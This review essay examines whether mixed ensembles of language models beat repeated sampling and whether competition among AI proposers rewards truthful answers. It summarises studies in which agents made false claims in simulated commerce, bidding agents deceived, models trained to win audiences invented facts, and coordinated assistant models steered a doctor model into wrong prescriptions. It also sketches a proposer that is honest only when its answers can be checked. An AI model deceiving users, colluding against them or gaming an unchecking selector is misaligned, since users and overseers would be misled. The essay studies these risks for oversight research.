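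The evidence on training methods is limited. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. Using Mamba instead of the usual transformer architecture did not seem to be enough to make errors more varied. Kim and colleagues found a 7.6-point effect of shared architecture, but it is hard to interpret because models with the same architecture may also descend from the same trained model.

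The most obvious possible causes of shared errors are common data and training on other models' outputs, but none of these studies tests either directly. Developers seldom publish their training data in enough detail to allow it. The near-identical errors of the Google and Writer models suggest a common origin, but this evidence is circumstantial. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) suggests planting harmless marker text in public sources to reveal which models learned from them. Until someone does this at scale, builders have to treat the cause of most shared errors as unknown.

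### How to measure independence

The engineer can find out how much her five models' mistakes overlap without knowing the cause, but she needs better evidence than their brand names. Ghanem points out that models from different companies may still learn from the same public data or descend from a common base model. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect any extra correlation between models of the same family.

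She could start with a few hundred past server failures whose causes she knows, and have each model diagnose them before she shows it any other model's answer, because discussion would spoil the measurement. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model discuss their estimates for three rounds, the spread of answers fell by 93% while their shared error barely changed.

For each pair of models, she can then use Nogueira and colleagues' test. If one model fails F₁ of T cases and another fails F₂, independence predicts F₁F₂/T joint failures, with a standard deviation of

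√(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂)/(T²(T − 1))).

Suppose the two models fail on 30 and 40 of 200 cases. If their failures were independent, she would expect 6 joint failures, give or take 2. If she finds 18, the models fail together three times as often as expected, and chance is not a plausible explanation. Some of that excess will come from cases that are hard for every model. She could get an idea of how much by looking at routine and unusual failures separately; Nogueira and colleagues found more overlap on the unusual inputs. She should also count how often the two models gave the same wrong diagnosis, since matching errors defeat a vote.

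Measuring how often two models fail together takes a larger test when the models are accurate. Two models that are each right 95% of the time will each fail about 10 of 200 cases. If their errors are independent, they will both fail the same case only 0.5 times on average, so measuring the overlap with any precision would take thousands of cases.

Pairwise numbers also don't determine how a group of five will vote, so she should run the vote. If the models average 80% and independent errors would give 94%, a vote that scores 86% has gained 6 of the 14 points that independence would have added, or 43%. She should also compare that 86% with her best single model, because several of the ensembles in these studies would not have beaten theirs.

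If another model acts as judge or critic, its independence from the proposers needs a separate test. Ghanem proposes comparing how often that model misses a proposer's errors with how often it misses errors from elsewhere. For example, a critic that misses 20% of the errors an engineer planted but 50% of the proposer's is 2.5 times as likely to miss the proposer's errors, which are the ones it is meant to catch.

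If she has no cases with known answers, she can use Tieman and Markou's compression measure as a rough substitute. They used it to pick varied groups of five models and compared them with other groups of similar ability. Under majority vote, the varied groups gave 72.4 right and 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 71.6 right and 12.7 wrong for the others. The gain is small, but choosing the groups required only the models' replies to unrelated prompts. Whichever method she uses, she will have to repeat it when a developer updates one of the models, because the new version may fail on different cases.

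## Does a mixed ensemble beat asking the best model many times?

Asking five models costs the engineer roughly five times as much as asking one. For the same money, she could ask the model with the best record five times and apply the same selector to its answers. A mixed ensemble is worth building only if it produces better answers than this method.

Many published comparisons use a weaker baseline than asking the best model many times. Some compare an ensemble with a single answer from one model, which credits the ensemble with gains that repetition alone would have produced. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyses an experiment by Choi and colleagues that shows how large those gains can be. Across 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A vote among five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time,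 nearly 8 points higher. After the agents debated, accuracy fell to 71.5%.

Other comparisons use the average member as the baseline. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models that scored almost the same on a general-knowledge test, at 66.2% and 66.4%. When a model merged six answers into one, the result scored 69.0% with six answers from Qwen, 71.3% with six from Llama, and 70.7% with three from each. The mixture beat the average of the two single-model groups but not the better one. The models' individual scores were almost no help in predicting which group would do better, so the average is a fair baseline for someone who has only those scores. An engineer with a few hundred past failures on file can instead test the groups to see which is better.

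### How a mixed ensemble runs

The simplest ensembles collect independent proposals and then take a vote. Others add a step in between, in which the models read each other's proposals and revise their own, or another model merges all the proposals into a new answer.

*Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026) describes a more elaborate procedure. In each round, three models write proposals, and the software shares them under names that hide who wrote them. Each model divides up to 100 points among the other models' proposals. The software takes the square root of each score before averaging, so 64 points count only twice as much as 16. The proposal with the highest average becomes the current answer. In the next round, every model sees the opening of each proposal, all the scores and the criticism of its own work.

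With three models of at most 21 billion parameters, this procedure raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 53.9% to 80.0%, and the ensemble beat each of its members. It took an average of 3.8 rounds per problem, each with three proposals and three sets of scores, for a total of about 23 outputs. Beating each member does not show that the ensemble would beat 23 answers from the best one.

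Exchange also costs more than the number of answers suggests, because every model has to read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many separate answers the same amount of text would buy. If K models answer in each of T rounds, and from the second round on each reads the other models' previous answers, the cost is equal to that of

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the written answer's share of all the text in one call, including the prompt. The first term counts the calls and the second counts the extra reading. For five models, three rounds and r = 0.25, the total is 15 + 10 = 25. A fair baseline for that debate would be the best model asked 25 times.

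### Many models or many samples

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design, mixture-of-agents, that arranges several models in layers. Each model reads all the answers from the previous layer before writing its own. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge compares a system's replies with reference replies, a mixture of open models scored 65.1%, while GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 57.5%.

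Li and colleagues then tried the same design with repeated answers from one model. In their version of the test, a two-layer mixture of six open models scored 59.1%, while six answers from the strongest of them, WizardLM, scored 65.7%, with the same model merging the answers in both cases. The mixture did beat a single answer from WizardLM, which scored 53.1%. The other five models scored between 25.4% and 43.9% alone, and their answers probably lowered the mixture's score.

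Li and colleagues also estimated how much the merged answer depended on the proposers' average accuracy and on the variety of their answers, using about 70 combinations on each of three tests. Both helped, but accuracy mattered more on every test. Mixing was most likely to help when they pooled the three tests, because each model was strongest on a different one. Even then, only two of 13 mixtures beat six answers from the best all-round model, and by less than half a point. Using the strongest model for each test six times would have added almost 3 points more.

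Those models date from 2024. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, in all 455 possible trios. On average, a majority vote scored 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points below it on an easier one. But when Chen used only six models of similar accuracy, between 74% and 86.5%, three different models beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average, and did so in all 60 random splits of the data. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for two different models and 0.80 for two runs of one model.

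The table shows how mixed groups did against the same number of answers from their best member.

| Study | Mixed group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Six models of very different ability, general requests | −6.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Two almost equal models, general knowledge | −0.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Best of 13 mixtures, three tests pooled | +0.4 |
| Chen | Three models of similar accuracy | +2.7 |
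| Chen | Three models of similar accuracy, mathematics | +2.0 (could be chance) |

Mixing did worst by far when the members differed most in ability. When their abilities were similar, the gains were small, and one of the four results was still negative.

### Extra samples, exchange and longer thinking

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is much more favourable to mixing. It tested groups of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Sixteen agents using the same model scored 65.3% by vote, while four agents drawn from different models scored 67.3%. Two agents with different models and different role instructions, such as "careful logician", scored 67.7%. The best mixed groups with roles reached 76.9%.

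These differences are large, but the 65.3% is an average over three single-model groups, one for each model. The result therefore shows that mixing beats picking one of the three models at random and running it sixteen times, but not that it beats running the strongest model sixteen times.

*PACE*, by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, reports contrary evidence. It collects results for 516 multi-agent set-ups from nine studies and groups them by baseline. Compared with repeated samples or an equal-budget baseline, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not win in 74% of comparisons. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a system had beaten a single answer, it lost its lead once the baseline was several samples. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of such systems, so the average does not describe the field as a whole.

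Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a controlled test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 hard multiple-choice questions. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds and answered 56.7% correctly. A vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1% with about 30% less text, though the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. A two-layer mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same amount of compute, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. The debaters all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers, so agreement after a discussion was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement before it.

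The experiment provides little evidence about longer thinking, because Llama 3.1 8B has no extended reasoning mode. The best evidence in the audit comes from Tran and Kiela, who gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same amount of reasoning text. Over 96 comparisons, the two scored within a point of each other on average.

A simple model in *PACE* shows how discussion can lower accuracy even when it corrects many mistakes. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right beforehand, the round changes that share by

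(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative whenever p is above a/(a + b). If discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 80% gain 6 points and lose 8. The model assumes that a and b stay the same however many of the other agents are right, which is unlikely, but it explains why strong proposers have less to gain from talking.

The two studies mostly do not conflict, because *PACE* tests whether communication helps, while Yang and colleagues test whether variety helps. *PACE* counts a vote among different models as a baseline without communication, so its poor results for debate are not evidence against mixed voting. In Yang and colleagues' study, mixed groups did about as well by voting as by debating. Both studies are compatible with using an ensemble of different models that do not communicate.

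In an exploratory test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, two models much like those Yang and colleagues used. The agents' results became clearly less correlated, but the vote improved by only 0.3 points. The weaker baseline may explain much of the larger gain in Yang and colleagues' study, though the tests and group sizes also differed.

Agents have more reason to communicate when they hold different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with puzzles in which each of five agents saw only some of the relevant facts, and the facts they all saw favoured a wrong answer. The agents got 18.2% of the puzzles right by debating and 7.7% by voting, both below the 25% expected from guessing. A single model that saw all the facts got 92.5% right. An engineer who can give every model the complete logs should do that before she considers letting them communicate.

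### Which models to include

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if errors are independent, the best ensemble of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, adding a weaker model can be better than adding a stronger one.

Suppose the engineer has records of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and has chosen models A and B. Both were right in 70 cases and both were wrong in 10. They disagreed in the other 20, and each was right in half of those. She wants to add a third model and take a majority vote. A and B outvote the third model whenever they agree, so only its accuracy on the 20 disagreements affects the result.

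| Candidate | Right in all 100 cases | Right in the 20 disputed cases | Majority vote with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 82 | 12 | 82 |
| D | 74 | 16 | 86 |

C is the most accurate of the four, but a trio that includes it does no better than C alone. D is the least accurate but adds 4 points more than C does.

Turkmen and colleagues' method generalises this idea. It measures how much a new model's answer reduces uncertainty about the truth once the other models' answers are known, a quantity called conditional mutual information. Before the third model answers, each disputed case is a coin toss, or one bit of uncertainty. A model that is right in a share q of such cases removes

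1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. That is 0.03 bits per case for C and 0.28 for D. The method starts with the single most informative model and then repeatedly adds whichever model removes the most remaining uncertainty.

In a test on medical statements with 12 models, the method first picked GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, which both scored 82% to 83%. It then chose Qwen3-235B over other OpenAI models because, although it scored only 77.4%, its errors were more distinctive. Ensembles of five chosen this way were wrong 16.3% of the time, versus 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A simpler rule, which rewarded accuracy but penalised any overlap with the answers of models already chosen, picked GPT-4.1-nano early on, although it scored only 66.8%. The error rate under this rule levelled off at about 17.3%.

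The gain is real but small. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 16.9% of the time, so the five most accurate models together did no better than the best of them. Turkmen and colleagues compared their method with other ways of choosing different models, so we don't know whether five runs of GPT-5-chat would have done as well. Their selector also needs plenty of data, because it looks up which answer was usually right for each pattern of responses. Five models can produce 32 patterns of yes and no, and twelve can produce 4,096. Many of the 4,096 rarely occurred in the records, and the full set of 12 models did worse than a well-chosen few.

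It would be cheaper to predict from the question which model will be right and ask only that one. Chen tried several ways of doing this, and none reliably beat always using the best model. In one, GPT-5-mini received each question with a summary of every model's strengths, and it chose the same top model every time.

### Which selector to use

Multiple-choice tests understate how often every proposer is wrong, and no selector can correct those cases. Chen gave a pool of models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with the answer options and then without them. At least one model was right on every question when the options were shown, but every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 when they were not. A good selector can therefore improve results less on open questions like the engineer's than multiple-choice results suggest.

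Voting takes the least compute of any selection method, but it works poorly when the models differ in ability. One remedy is to give weaker models less weight. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found that equal weights suit models of similar strength with complementary errors. In a computer forensics test where one model was much stronger than the other, combining them helped only when the weaker one had between a twelfth and a sixth of the weight. With free-form answers, someone or something must also decide which answers count as the same before counting the votes.

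A judging model can compare arguments instead of following the majority, but repetition can still sway it. Kim gave a model one proposed answer, and then the same answer three times. Repetition cut the model's accuracy from 45.2% to 38.8% when the answers came from weaker proposers, and raised it from 55.3% to 58.7% when they came from stronger ones. That rise is about half the gain from seeing three different answers instead of one, so repetition alone could account for much of that gain.

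The judge should also see the evidence behind the proposals. In another of Kim's tests, a model answered 65.6% of questions correctly when given source documents, 47.2% when given only proposals based on them, and 65.7% when given both. On a second set of questions, adding proposals to the documents lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 80.7%.

Judging models can also favour their own work. Pecerskis and Smirnovs prevent this by banning self-scoring, but a judge can still favour models that resemble it, as the judges in Goel and colleagues' study did.

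Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) tested the effect of deliberately wrong proposals in *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*. They asked a model playing a doctor 50 questions about common medications, and instructed four assistant models to recommend the same wrong treatment, citing vague safety concerns and "updated protocols". When instructed to respect the majority, the doctor model gave a wrong prescription in 98% of cases. In one example, it acknowledged that guidelines recommended lisinopril for high blood pressure but prescribed hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, because the assistants agreed on it.

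A doctor model with neutral instructions also failed in 98% of cases, but that figure probably overstates the assistants' influence. Bashir and colleagues counted any departure from the reference prescription as a successful attack, even a different dose, and many of the neutral model's errors were different doses. In smaller trials, the neutral model failed even with two assistants, too few to mislead the model that followed the majority.

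Bashir and colleagues then added a verifier, a separate agent that compares the prescription with medical guidelines and can overrule the doctor. All 50 prescriptions were then correct, but the verifier had access to the reference answers, so a perfect score was close to guaranteed. The experiment shows that a trusted outside source can override a false consensus, but it does not show how well a verifier would do if it had to find and interpret the guidelines itself.

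An automatic check can provide such a source when the task allows one. It ignores how many proposers agree and how well they argue, so a single good proposal is enough. This makes variation between attempts valuable. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + a_N σ,

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred, so ten times the cost adds less than one standard deviation.

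*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 long, automatically scored tasks, including mathematical proofs and graphics-processor code. On one task, separate runs of a 27-billion-parameter model averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts 70.3 for the best of ten. The measured figure was 69.1. A team of ten agents that shared notes averaged 79.0.

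Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one. Communication helped here, unlike in most of the comparisons in *PACE*, perhaps because agents could test a borrowed idea against the scorer before relying on it. Keeping the teams apart prevented one team's bad idea from spreading to all the others.

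Automatic checks also change which model is best to ask many times. Wang and colleagues compared these teams with five runs of GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, at the same price. The teams won on four of eight tasks. The stronger model's scores varied little between runs, so repeating it gained little, while the cheaper model's best result kept improving. The engineer's baselines should therefore include both many runs of a cheap model and a few runs of an expensive one.

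An automatic check measures only what its author thought to measure. A fix that restarts the server every hour would pass a day-long test of memory use without fixing the bug. A person reading the proposal would notice, but people are slow and do not always agree. When two people marked 60 answers from Kim's experiments, they initially disagreed on eight, and the model that had done the original marking differed from their final verdict on ten. Those were short factual answers, and judging five plans for repairing a server is harder. The engineer can save time by running the automatic check first and reading only the fixes that pass.

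## Does competition between proposers reward true answers?

A selector can filter good proposals from bad ones whether or not the proposers care about being selected, but Drexler's argument about deception works only if they do.

### Where the rivalry acts

A fixed model answering one question may have no competitive incentive. Suppose the engineer sends her logs to five released models and applies the third one's fix. The other four keep the same parameters and lose no reward, and their input normally doesn't show that any other model answered. Each model would have given the same answer if she had asked it alone.

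Rivalry can still affect the answers in other ways. The engineer could tell each model that it has rivals, which matters if training has made the model tend to compete. A developer could train a model by rewarding the answers that a selector prefers. Developers could also compete for customers and design their models accordingly, even if the models have no information about that competition.

Models that know they have rivals may still make false claims. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a year-long simulation. The agents had instructions to run the business profitably, with no mention of honesty or deception. The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly for false claims of fact. The agents were writing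 to each other rather than to a user choosing an answer, and the study had no comparison group without rivals, so something other than competition may have caused the false claims.

In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid against one another had deception rates above 84% without being told to deceive. Giving them explicit permission to deceive made their bids more densely deceptive but did not help them win more often.

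### When truth helps a proposer win

Each of these routes rewards proposers for being selected, so it rewards true answers only if the selector can tell them from false ones.

Suppose two proposers each value being selected, and the selector picks a true answer over a false one with probability q. If both tell the truth or both lie, each wins half the time. If only one tells the truth, it wins with probability q and the other wins with probability 1 − q. So whatever its rival does, a proposer does better by telling the truth when q is above 50% and by lying when q is below 50%.

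The engineer's q varies by question. If she can test a fix, q may be 95%. If she can't, and a false explanation sounds more natural than the true one, q may be 40%. A proposer that can tell these cases apart does best by being honest in the first case and lying in the second. Rewarding it on both kinds of question would train it to do this, which would make a good record misleading.

*Verification Required* (2026) reports a similar effect in games where one language model tries to persuade another. When claims were harder to verify, the persuader gained and the receiver made worse decisions. A disclosure rule largely stopped persuaders from making things up, but they left out unfavourable facts instead.

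Penalties for false claims can reduce deception, but competition can weaken their effect. In the simulated market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), combining seller reputations with warrants, which back sellers' claims, brought deception close to zero when sellers faced high fees or debt. In a price war, deception was about as common with this combination as with reputations alone.

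### Developers who want to influence a user

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, make the most detailed case that competition can produce good advice from systems with bad aims. Their strategic players are mainly the developers, though they say the same analysis could apply to AI systems that train other systems. The game has four steps:

1. Each developer commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its system replies to any message. In practice, this means releasing a model with fixed parameters.
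2. The user learns all the rules and decides how to question the systems.
3. Chance settles the facts. The user observes some of them, and the systems all observe the same additional information.
4. The user talks to each system privately and takes the action that she then expects to be best.

Everyone's payoff depends on the user's action and the facts. A developer gains nothing from being selected except the chance to influence what the user does.

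The main assumption is that the user's aims lie close to a weighted average of the systems' aims. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to system i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. The number ε is the alignment error. No single system has to share the user's aims, but their differences from her have to roughly cancel.

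Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and each is right for half the patients. The right drug is worth 10 points to a patient and the wrong one 4. Each system's score is the patient's points, plus 8 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Patient's benefit | System A's payoff | System B's payoff | Average of the two |
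|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| A | B | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| B | A | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| B | B | 10 | 10 | 18 | 14 |

System A always prefers drug A, and system B always prefers drug B. But the doctor prescribes exactly one of the drugs, so the average payoff is always the patient's benefit plus 4. The biases cancel, so ε is zero.

Suppose both systems give useless advice and the doctor prescribes A to everyone. Patients get 7 points on average, system A gets 15 and system B gets 7. If system B revealed what each patient needs, the doctor would always prescribe correctly and system B would get 14 instead of 7, so it has a reason to tell the truth.

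The same reasoning rules out every other bad outcome. If patients get V points on average, the two systems' payoffs total 2V + 8. When the doctor knows the truth, V is 10 and each system gets 14. If V is below 10, the payoffs total less than 28, so at least one system gets less than 14 and would gain by revealing the truth. The only stable outcome (a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone) is therefore that the doctor always prescribes the right drug.

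### The three results

Collina and colleagues' first theorem generalises this argument. It assumes that a perfectly aligned system could tell the user her best action. Under that assumption, she does at most 2ε worse in every Nash equilibrium than she would with that system.

The second result requires only a system that could teach the user roughly how good each action is, but the user has to behave in a fixed way. She reports her current estimates honestly in every round, then picks an action at random, favouring better ones. If μₐ is her estimate for action a, she chooses it with probability proportional to exp(λμₐ), where a higher λ means fewer deliberately suboptimal choices. Her information and the systems' information must also be substitutes, meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Under these conditions, she does almost as well as possible with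 everyone's information combined. The remaining losses come from the alignment error, her random choices, and estimation errors that shrink as the conversation gets longer.

This guarantee would require impossibly long conversations. With four possible actions and a 1% chance of failure, the bound requires about 10¹⁵ rounds to reduce her estimation error for each action to 0.1. Real conversations might converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

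In the third result, the user evaluates all the systems in advance and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. She again does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned system, with no further assumption about what such a system could teach her. This is the most general of the three results, but in it the systems compete to be the one she uses, not to answer each question. An engineer relying on it would test five systems and sign up for one, rather than put every question to all five.

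### What the guarantees leave out

For any of this to work, developers have to take their rivals into account, even if their systems' biases cancel out. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears from two systems, one that aims for convictions and one that aims for acquittals. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge's aims are exactly the sum of the two systems' aims. If each system acts as though it were the only adviser, the first calls everyone guilty. The second calls all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones innocent, which is just few enough guilty ones for the judge to acquit whenever it says "innocent". The judge then gets a third of the verdicts wrong, no better than convicting everyone.

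A single adviser can also fail to help. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a user who guesses a series of yes-or-no facts while an adviser wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. If the facts are independent, the adviser's best strategy leaves the user no better off than without advice. If the facts are related, she may gain from the advice, but by at most half of what she could achieve alone.

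The user also has to know the conversation rules. Collina and colleagues suggest that she can learn them from experience with each product. That works for habits that show up in ordinary use, but not for the selectively honest systems that Drexler's proposal is supposed to handle, because their rules look the same as an honest system's until she asks a question she can't check.

Competition does not cancel a bias that all the systems share. Suppose 40% of patients need drug A, 40% need drug B and 20% need only rest. A patient scores 10 points for the right treatment and 4 for a wrong one. Each of two systems gets the patient's score, plus 8 points if the doctor prescribes either drug. The systems can correctly tell the doctor who needs B and recommend A for everyone else. Two thirds of the patients recommended A do need it, so the doctor follows the advice. Patients then average 8.8 points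 instead of 10, while each system averages 16.8, the most it could get, so neither has any reason to expose the other.

Full honesty is also a Nash equilibrium here. If one system reveals everything, the other changes nothing by lying. Each gets 16.4 points, less than they would get by switching to the misleading advice together, but neither can gain by switching alone. Collina and colleagues define equilibrium by what a single developer can gain, and their proofs do not cover several developers switching together. Systems that share an aim that conflicts with the user's can all gain from making her worse off, though the theorems do not show whether they would manage to do so. They can't all gain this way when their biases cancel exactly, as with the two sponsored drugs.

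*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar guarantee holds if developers can tailor their systems to each user. But if each developer has to offer everyone the same model, there can be equilibria in which the systems reveal almost nothing useful. A developer may withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it.

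### Do the biases of real models cancel?

One hopeful case is that every developer tries to serve the user but misses in its own random way. Collina and colleagues show that k independent systems are then enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

k > ln(2 × actions × states/δ)/(2ε²).

With 5 possible fixes, 20 possible causes, an alignment error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound requires 415 systems. It is conservative, so fewer might be enough. But it assumes that the systems' errors are independent, and developers who use similar data and methods may well build systems that err in the same direction.

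Collina and colleagues tested the condition on three kinds of judgement. For ethics, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 scenarios as an ordinary person would, and these ratings stood in for the user's aims. The same model then rated the scenarios under 100 reworded prompts, which stood in for imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted combination of these 100 versions had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. For films, the target was real viewers' average rating, and the reduction was about 75%. A simple average of all 100 versions did worse on films than the best single version, so the choice of weights mattered.

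In the third test, Collina and colleagues used opinion polls to compare the answers of individual Americans with those of nine language models on topics such as race, gender and climate. Weighted combinations of the models again came closer to each person's views than the best single model did, and adding models generally reduced the error.

These tests show that differences in judgement can partly cancel out. They are weaker evidence about aims, since a model that overrates a film is not trying to get anyone to watch it. They also measure average error, whereas the theorems depend on the largest error across all actions and states of the facts. A single lie that all the systems favour could violate the theorems' condition while barely changing the average.

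Collina and colleagues also simulated the selection game with small tables of payoffs for up to six systems. In each round, a system the user had not picked could offer a new rule if both it and the user would gain. The user always ended up at or above the level the theory guarantees, and adding a second system usually helped a lot. No language models played the game, so the simulation tests the mathematics and not whether developers or models behave this way.

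### Rivals who persuade

The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition brings out all the relevant facts when the parties can provide verifiable information. They found that competition is not generally enough if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The engineer is assumed to be poorly informed, so she needs proposers with opposed interests, not just several proposers.

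Competition can even reduce what people learn. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) imagine two drug companies that can each reveal how well their drug works for each patient or stay silent. Each drug works well for 20% of patients. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well.

| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 reveals |
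|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

The entries are the shares of customers who buy from company 1 and company 2. Whatever its rival does, each company sells more by staying silent, because revealing a drug's failures sends customers to the other company. So both stay silent and sell to 25% each. If they colluded to maximise total sales, both would reveal and sell to 34% each, and customers would be better informed than they are under competition.

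The result changes if each company can also reveal how well the other's drug works. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition never reveals less than collusion, whatever the parties want, if and only if each party can, on its own, produce any more informative outcome that the parties could reach together. A model that can comment only on its own fix is in the same position as the silent drug company. The engineer therefore has another reason to give every model the full logs, and a reason to ask each one to find faults in the others' fixes.

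More rivals can also help. In the model of *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each party wants the user to choose its own proposal and decides how much to reveal about that proposal's quality. The parties reveal more as their number grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment (*Competition in Persuasion*, 2021), two competing parties revealed more in total than one did. Under these conditions, five proposers should therefore be better than one, but they would not guarantee the whole truth.

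### Debate

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue for opposing answers and a judge declares a winner. Each system is rewarded only for winning, so one system's gain is always the other's loss. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. An ensemble, by contrast, doesn't guarantee that any proposer will argue for the right answer, because all five can give the same wrong one.

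In theory, debate can greatly extend what a limited judge can decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the original result that, if the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving them directly would take far too long. Real debaters do not play perfectly, so experiments are needed to measure how much of this advantage remains in practice.

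*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies in which judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single AI adviser that was assigned the wrong answer half the time. But according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), early debates about reading passages often failed to beat simple baselines. That paper instead has the systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

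The judge makes a large difference. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate was the most successful of four oversight games at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw. In all four, success became less likely as the overseen system grew stronger. That is a problem for Drexler's proposal, which he intends for systems far more capable than their users.

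### Training models to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when training rewards a model for winning over an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and posting about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each read both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

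After training, each model competed against its original version on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages against the source texts. The table gives the results for the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
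| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

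Some of these changes are very small. Llama's sales pitches included about three more misleading pitches in 1,024, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. The near-tripling for Qwen's social media posts is much harder to attribute to chance. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate while also winning more often. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased, but false claims in the election messages did not increase on average.

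So training a model to win does not always make it less truthful, but it does little to reward truthfulness when the audience can't check the claims. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, not the product description, so they couldn't tell an invented feature from a real one. An engineer who rates fixes by how convincing they sound would give her models' developers the same kind of training signal. If she ran each fix for a day before rating it, a false diagnosis would usually lose.

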